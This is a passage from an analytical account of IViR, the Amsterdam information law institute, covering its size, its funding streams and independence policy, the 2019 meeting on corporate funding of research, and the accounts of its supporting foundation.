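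Van Eechoud, who had been at IViR since 1996 and a professor since 2012, became acting dean of the law school in January 2024. The university's executive board then appointed her dean for four years from 1 January 2025. IViR said it would miss her as a scholar, though the staff list of July 2026 still includes her.

That list had 51 people, made up of the board, 12 senior researchers, 26 research and teaching staff and six support staff. This is a headcount, so it can't be compared directly with the 12 full-time equivalents in the 2009 assessment. Some people on the list have their main job elsewhere. Ot van Daalen, for example, has since become professor of privacy and AI law at the Amsterdam Business School and will work at IViR one day a week. Others have moved into more secure positions, including Paddy Leerssen, who became assistant professor in platform regulation on 1 September 2026.

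### How large is IViR?

IViR has claimed for some years to be one of the largest centres in its field. It already did so in *About Us*, a page on its former website written some time after July 2014, when it had "over 25 researchers". Its July 2026 list has about 45 names, excluding support staff. The claim has stayed the same despite this considerable growth, which suggests that IViR never based it on a regular count of its competitors.

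A count would also depend on which organisations are included in the field. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports a core team of 28 in its *Annual Report 2025*, up from 20 the year before. IViR's list is longer, but LawAI is an independent organisation that specialises in AI, and a core team is not the same as everyone with a profile on a website. University centres for law and technology, such as those in Leuven and Tilburg, would be a better comparison if they counted part-time researchers and doctoral candidates in the same way. IViR publishes no such comparison. With about 45 researchers, it is clearly large for an institute in a legal specialism, but its world ranking has not been established.

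## How the research is paid for and how its independence is protected

The three streams of money leave IViR's researchers different amounts of freedom.

First-stream money, which comes through the university, pays for the institute's own research programme. According to the *Research* page on IViR's former website, the programme has public funding because information law is a research priority area of both the university and the law faculty. Researchers do not have to compete for this money or deliver a particular study in return.

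In the second stream, researchers propose a question and a funder decides whether to pay for it. In October 2025, IViR announced that João Quintais had won a Vidi, a personal grant from NWO, for his project on the moderation of generative AI content (IViR, 2025). The ERC grants of Natali Helberger and Balázs Bodó are also part of this stream. According to TU Delft, the AlgoSoc programme received a much larger sum, €21.3 million, but IViR shares it with researchers at other universities.

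Clients set the questions for research in the third stream. IViR says its usual clients are the Dutch government and international bodies such as the Council of Europe, the European Commission and the OECD. NGOs and private parties commission research only occasionally.

In the copyright studies behind the quarrel with the European Commission, the Commission set several of the questions but did not decide the conclusions. This is good evidence that IViR can disagree with a paying client, though it is only one case, and a company whose profits depended on the result might have pressed harder.

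### Growth on temporary money

All of IViR's growth up to 2007 came from second- and third-stream funding, and Dommering added that only this money had allowed it to bring in younger people. IViR later described commissioned research as a way to grow "even in times of tightening faculty budgets".

Project money ends with the project, and so do many of the jobs it pays for. This gives a director with salaries to cover a reason to accept commissions that suit the institute poorly. To guard against this, IViR requires every new project to fall within its research programme, address an important scientific question and have the potential to influence the information society. Government commissions meet the last condition fairly easily because they usually concern planned legislation.

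Dommering disliked how academic funders distributed their money. He thought NWO's special programme for information technology and law had given the field an important push, but it had ended and nothing similar had replaced it. He complained that NWO's general programmes often gave research no direction. Groups that could have worked together developed overlapping plans and competed for small and medium-sized projects. They also lost much research time to failed applications.

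He was even harsher about the periodic assessments of research quality. Committees reported honourably on who was at the top, rising or falling, but no extra money followed. He wrote that the assessments gave him a "Voskuilian" feeling, a reference to J.J. Voskuil, whose novels describe decades of office routine at an Amsterdam research institute. He proposed renaming the *visitatiecommissie* (assessment committee) the *bezoekingscommissie*, roughly "committee of affliction".

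Dommering gives no figures for the hours lost or the number of failed applications, so it is hard to tell how much was wasted. He also does not mention that competition has the advantage of outside judges, whereas a faculty dividing its own budget may favour its existing groups. IViR has since done well in these competitions. One of his objections does not apply to AlgoSoc, which pays groups at several universities to work together.

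### Tests for accepting money

According to IViR's *Academic Integrity*, the institute's policy on funding, researchers must be free to choose their questions and methods and to decide which findings to publish. Before accepting money, IViR considers the following:

- whether the proposal and the contract meet the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity
- whether the money fits the mix of streams that the institute wants, so that it does not come to depend on a single source
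- how the money fits the funder's own strategic agenda, and whether IViR finds that agenda acceptable

The test of the funder's agenda is the least common of these. A funder can influence a field without changing any findings, by paying for research on some questions and not others. Suppose a platform company paid for ten studies of the harm done by excessive filtering and none of its own market power. Checking each project separately would not reveal the bias, because every study could be honest while the literature as a whole still favoured the company.

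But the test relies heavily on the judgement of IViR, which needs the money it is assessing. The policy includes no examples of an unacceptable agenda, sets no maximum share for any one funder, and does not name the people who decide.

IViR also refuses consultancy work. It bases this rule on the declaration of scientific independence of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and on European principles of research integrity. The line between consultancy and commissioned research is not obvious, since a client pays for both. Presumably the difference is that a consultant serves the client's interests and may keep the results confidential, while a researcher must be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

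IViR promises to publish an overview of its funding mix on its website and to update it every year, but none could be found, including on its policy page and its pages on research and financing. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the funding comes from each of the three streams. The research page links to a self-assessment, but that covers 2009 to 2015 and is too old to show the current shares.

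Even an up-to-date overview would show the size of the third stream but not how much of it came from business, because IViR groups companies with ministries and the European Parliament in that stream. A list of funders and amounts would be more useful.

### The "Money talks?" meeting of 2019

On 23 October 2019, IViR organised a meeting in Amsterdam for the European branch of an international network of internet research centres. The meeting was about corporate funding of information law research, a subject that two recent controversies had made urgent.

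The first began in 2017, when an American group called the Campaign for Accountability identified 329 papers on public policy that Google had funded directly or indirectly. It emerged only later that the group was itself partly funded by Oracle, which was fighting Google in court. The call for papers, IViR's *UPDATE & EXTENDED DEADLINE* (2019), cites this as an example of how complicated the problem of hidden corporate influence is.

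The other controversy was over the 2018 Amsterdam Privacy Conference at the University of Amsterdam, which had Palantir, an American data-analysis company, as a "platinum" sponsor. Two research groups withdrew. One of them, DATACTIVE, explained in *Why we won't be at APC 2018* (2018) that it refused to legitimise companies accused of enabling human rights abuses. In *Funding Matters*, ten Oever (2018) asked colleagues to sign an open letter from privacy scholars and advocates expressing dismay at the sponsorship. Goanta (2018) defended her decision not to sign in *Why I didn't sign the Fundingmatters.tech petition*. The dispute was about the conference's sponsor, not IViR's own funding.

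A year later IViR put Palantir on its funders' panel. According to IViR's *PROGRAM* (2019), which was still tentative when IViR last changed it the day before the meeting, the members were:

- Lino Paula of the ERC's executive agency
- Alla García of the Open Society Initiative for Europe
- John Grant, a civil liberties engineer at Palantir
- Niek Brunsveld, a policy adviser at the University of Amsterdam

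Mireille van Eechoud was to chair the panel. The invitation to Palantir fits an argument in the call for papers that serious discussion of contentious policy needs companies to take part. But the meeting was by invitation only and under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear without revealing who said it. This probably made people franker, but it also means that outsiders can't find out how Palantir answered its critics, which is awkward for a meeting partly about transparency.

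The sessions also covered topics other than money. One paper examined how Google Scholar, the free search engine for academic work, might have affected scholarship and to whom it was accountable. A company can gain influence over researchers without paying them if they all depend on its service.

*Money Talks?* (2020), the organisers' 12-page report, concludes that transparency about funding is essential but will not solve the problem alone. That seems right, because even when a footnote names the sponsor, readers don't learn about the studies that nobody wanted to sponsor.

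The report concluded that any discussion of funding must include data access and infrastructure deals, and that corporate funding is sometimes the only way to get critical resources. A researcher who studies a platform may then have to choose between depending on the company and dropping the study. This choice is less stark than it was in 2019, because the Digital Services Act now gives approved researchers a legal route to some data from the largest platforms.

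The participants found it difficult to decide in advance which kinds of funding are acceptable in which situations. They suggested that universities may need new bodies or procedures to review funding for the risk of biased results, damaged reputations and funders taking over the research agenda. *Money Talks?* argues that the temptation to influence research grows when the future rules of the information society are at stake, and that the integrity of individual scholars is then not enough. It also describes public funding bodies as both part of the problem and part of the solution.

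IViR's integrity policy follows some of this advice. It mentions Horizon Europe, which began in 2021, so the institute probably wrote or revised the text after the meeting. IViR now considers funding for the institute as a whole and looks at the funder's agenda. But the policy covers only money, so if a company gave IViR a valuable dataset but no money, the gift would not appear in the funding mix.

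### A donation, quantum research and law firms

Robert Glushko and Pamela Samuelson gave the Amsterdam Law School money to set up a student lab that is affiliated with IViR and named after them. The announcement by the Information Law and Policy Lab does not include the amount. Glushko is a cognitive scientist who co-founded three companies. Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, had worked with IViR for years, taught on its summer course in copyright and became an honorary professor in Amsterdam in 2002. The couple had already supported several similar projects in the United States and Canada.

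Selected master's students work at the lab under the supervision of IViR's staff. The students intervene in political debates and in court cases on matters of principle, in the Netherlands and at European level. Bernt Hugenholtz called it the first lab of its kind in Europe.

The donors' agenda is easy to accept, since they want students to use information law in the public interest and no company obviously profits. But IViR was dealing with a close colleague who is also prominent in copyright debates. The lab tries to change the law as well as study it, so its choice of causes matters as much as the accuracy of its work. A research integrity check would find nothing wrong even if the lab always took the donors' side. The announcement mentions no role for the donors in choosing cases, which is reassuring, but it doesn't explicitly rule one out.

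Joris van Hoboken's research group on the law and governance of quantum technology began "with the support of QDNL", IViR reports. QDNL is Quantum Delta NL, the organisation behind the Dutch national programme for quantum technology. It wants the technology to succeed, while the group studies what limits the law should set. That doesn't make the research biased, and a promoter may well want to hear about legal problems early. But QDNL has this interest even though its money is largely public, so keeping companies out is not enough to ensure an acceptable agenda.

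In the same announcement, the institute mentions that Microsoft supported Van Hoboken's earlier chair in Brussels. IViR's policy did not apply because another university had accepted that support, but the disclosure at least let readers judge for themselves.

The funding rules hardly apply to outside jobs. Dommering worked as an advocate while he was director, first at Buruma & Maris in The Hague and from 1995 at Stibbe in Amsterdam. He moved to Brinkhof in 2005, after stepping down as director. He writes that he took part in many of the most talked-about court cases in the institute's field.

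This had clear advantages for an institute that studied such cases. But an advocate has to argue the client's side, and a scholar who is also an advocate has a reason to criticise less harshly the arguments a client may need later. IViR's present tests would not detect this conflict, because the fees go to the lawyer, not the institute. The ban on consultancy would not prevent it either if it covers only work the institute takes on. Dommering named his firms in his history, but not his clients.

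His successors also had links with law firms. The firm Brinkhof has a profile of Hugenholtz, and Martin Senftleben litigated for Bird & Bird. These links do not show that either of them practised while he was director.

### The IViR fund

Stichting IViR-fonds is a separate foundation that uses past donations to support the institute. G.J. Kemper chairs its board, which includes Dommering and Q.R. Kroes. The foundation has the Dutch tax status for public-benefit organisations, and IViR's *ANBI* page links to its accounts for each year from 2018 to 2025, so its finances are much easier to follow than the institute's.

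The figures below, in euros, come from Stichting IViR-fonds' *Jaarrekening 2024* (2025) and *Jaarrekening 2025* (2026). An accountant compiled both sets of accounts but did not audit them.

| Year | Donations paid out | Interest received | Bank costs | Balance on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,000 | 1,045 | 139 | 271,590 |
| 2024 | 15,000 | 2,706 | 180 | 259,116 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2,566 | 151 | 261,531 |

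The Stichting IViR-fonds is worth little more than 1% of the AlgoSoc grant. Under a standing arrangement, IViR can receive up to €15,000 a year from the fund when it needs the money. IViR drew nothing in 2022, according to the fund's *Verslag 2022*.

The foundation's plans conflict on whether IViR used the arrangement in 2024. Stichting IViR-fonds' *Beleidsplan 2025* says it did not, while *Beleidsplan 2026* says it drew the maximum. The later plan is correct, because the accounts include a payment of €15,000, which *Verslag activiteiten Stichting IViR Fonds 2024* confirms was a contribution to regular expenses. The mistaken sentence is almost identical to one in the 2022 report, so the board may have copied it from an older text.

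The documents also differ on who received the money. The accounts list a "Stichting informatierecht", the activity report lists a "Stichting IViR", and the policy plans list IViR. The first name resembles that of the foundation set up in 1986 to promote information law, but the documents do not show that the two are the same body.

The fund can also support new projects, usually with up to €10,000 each. Applicants must provide a scientific justification, a precise budget and a list of other possible funders, and the board may give considerable weight to a project's value for IViR's reputation. In 2022 the fund promised money for a ceremony to close a research master's programme. It admitted in Stichting IViR-fonds' *Verslag 2023* that this did not meet its requirements, but it thought the publicity worth supporting. IViR had not claimed the money by the end of 2023.

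The board expected to start supporting a visiting scholar programme in 2026 and to receive no income that year. If IViR drew the full €15,000 every year, the fund would last about 17 years without interest or new donations.
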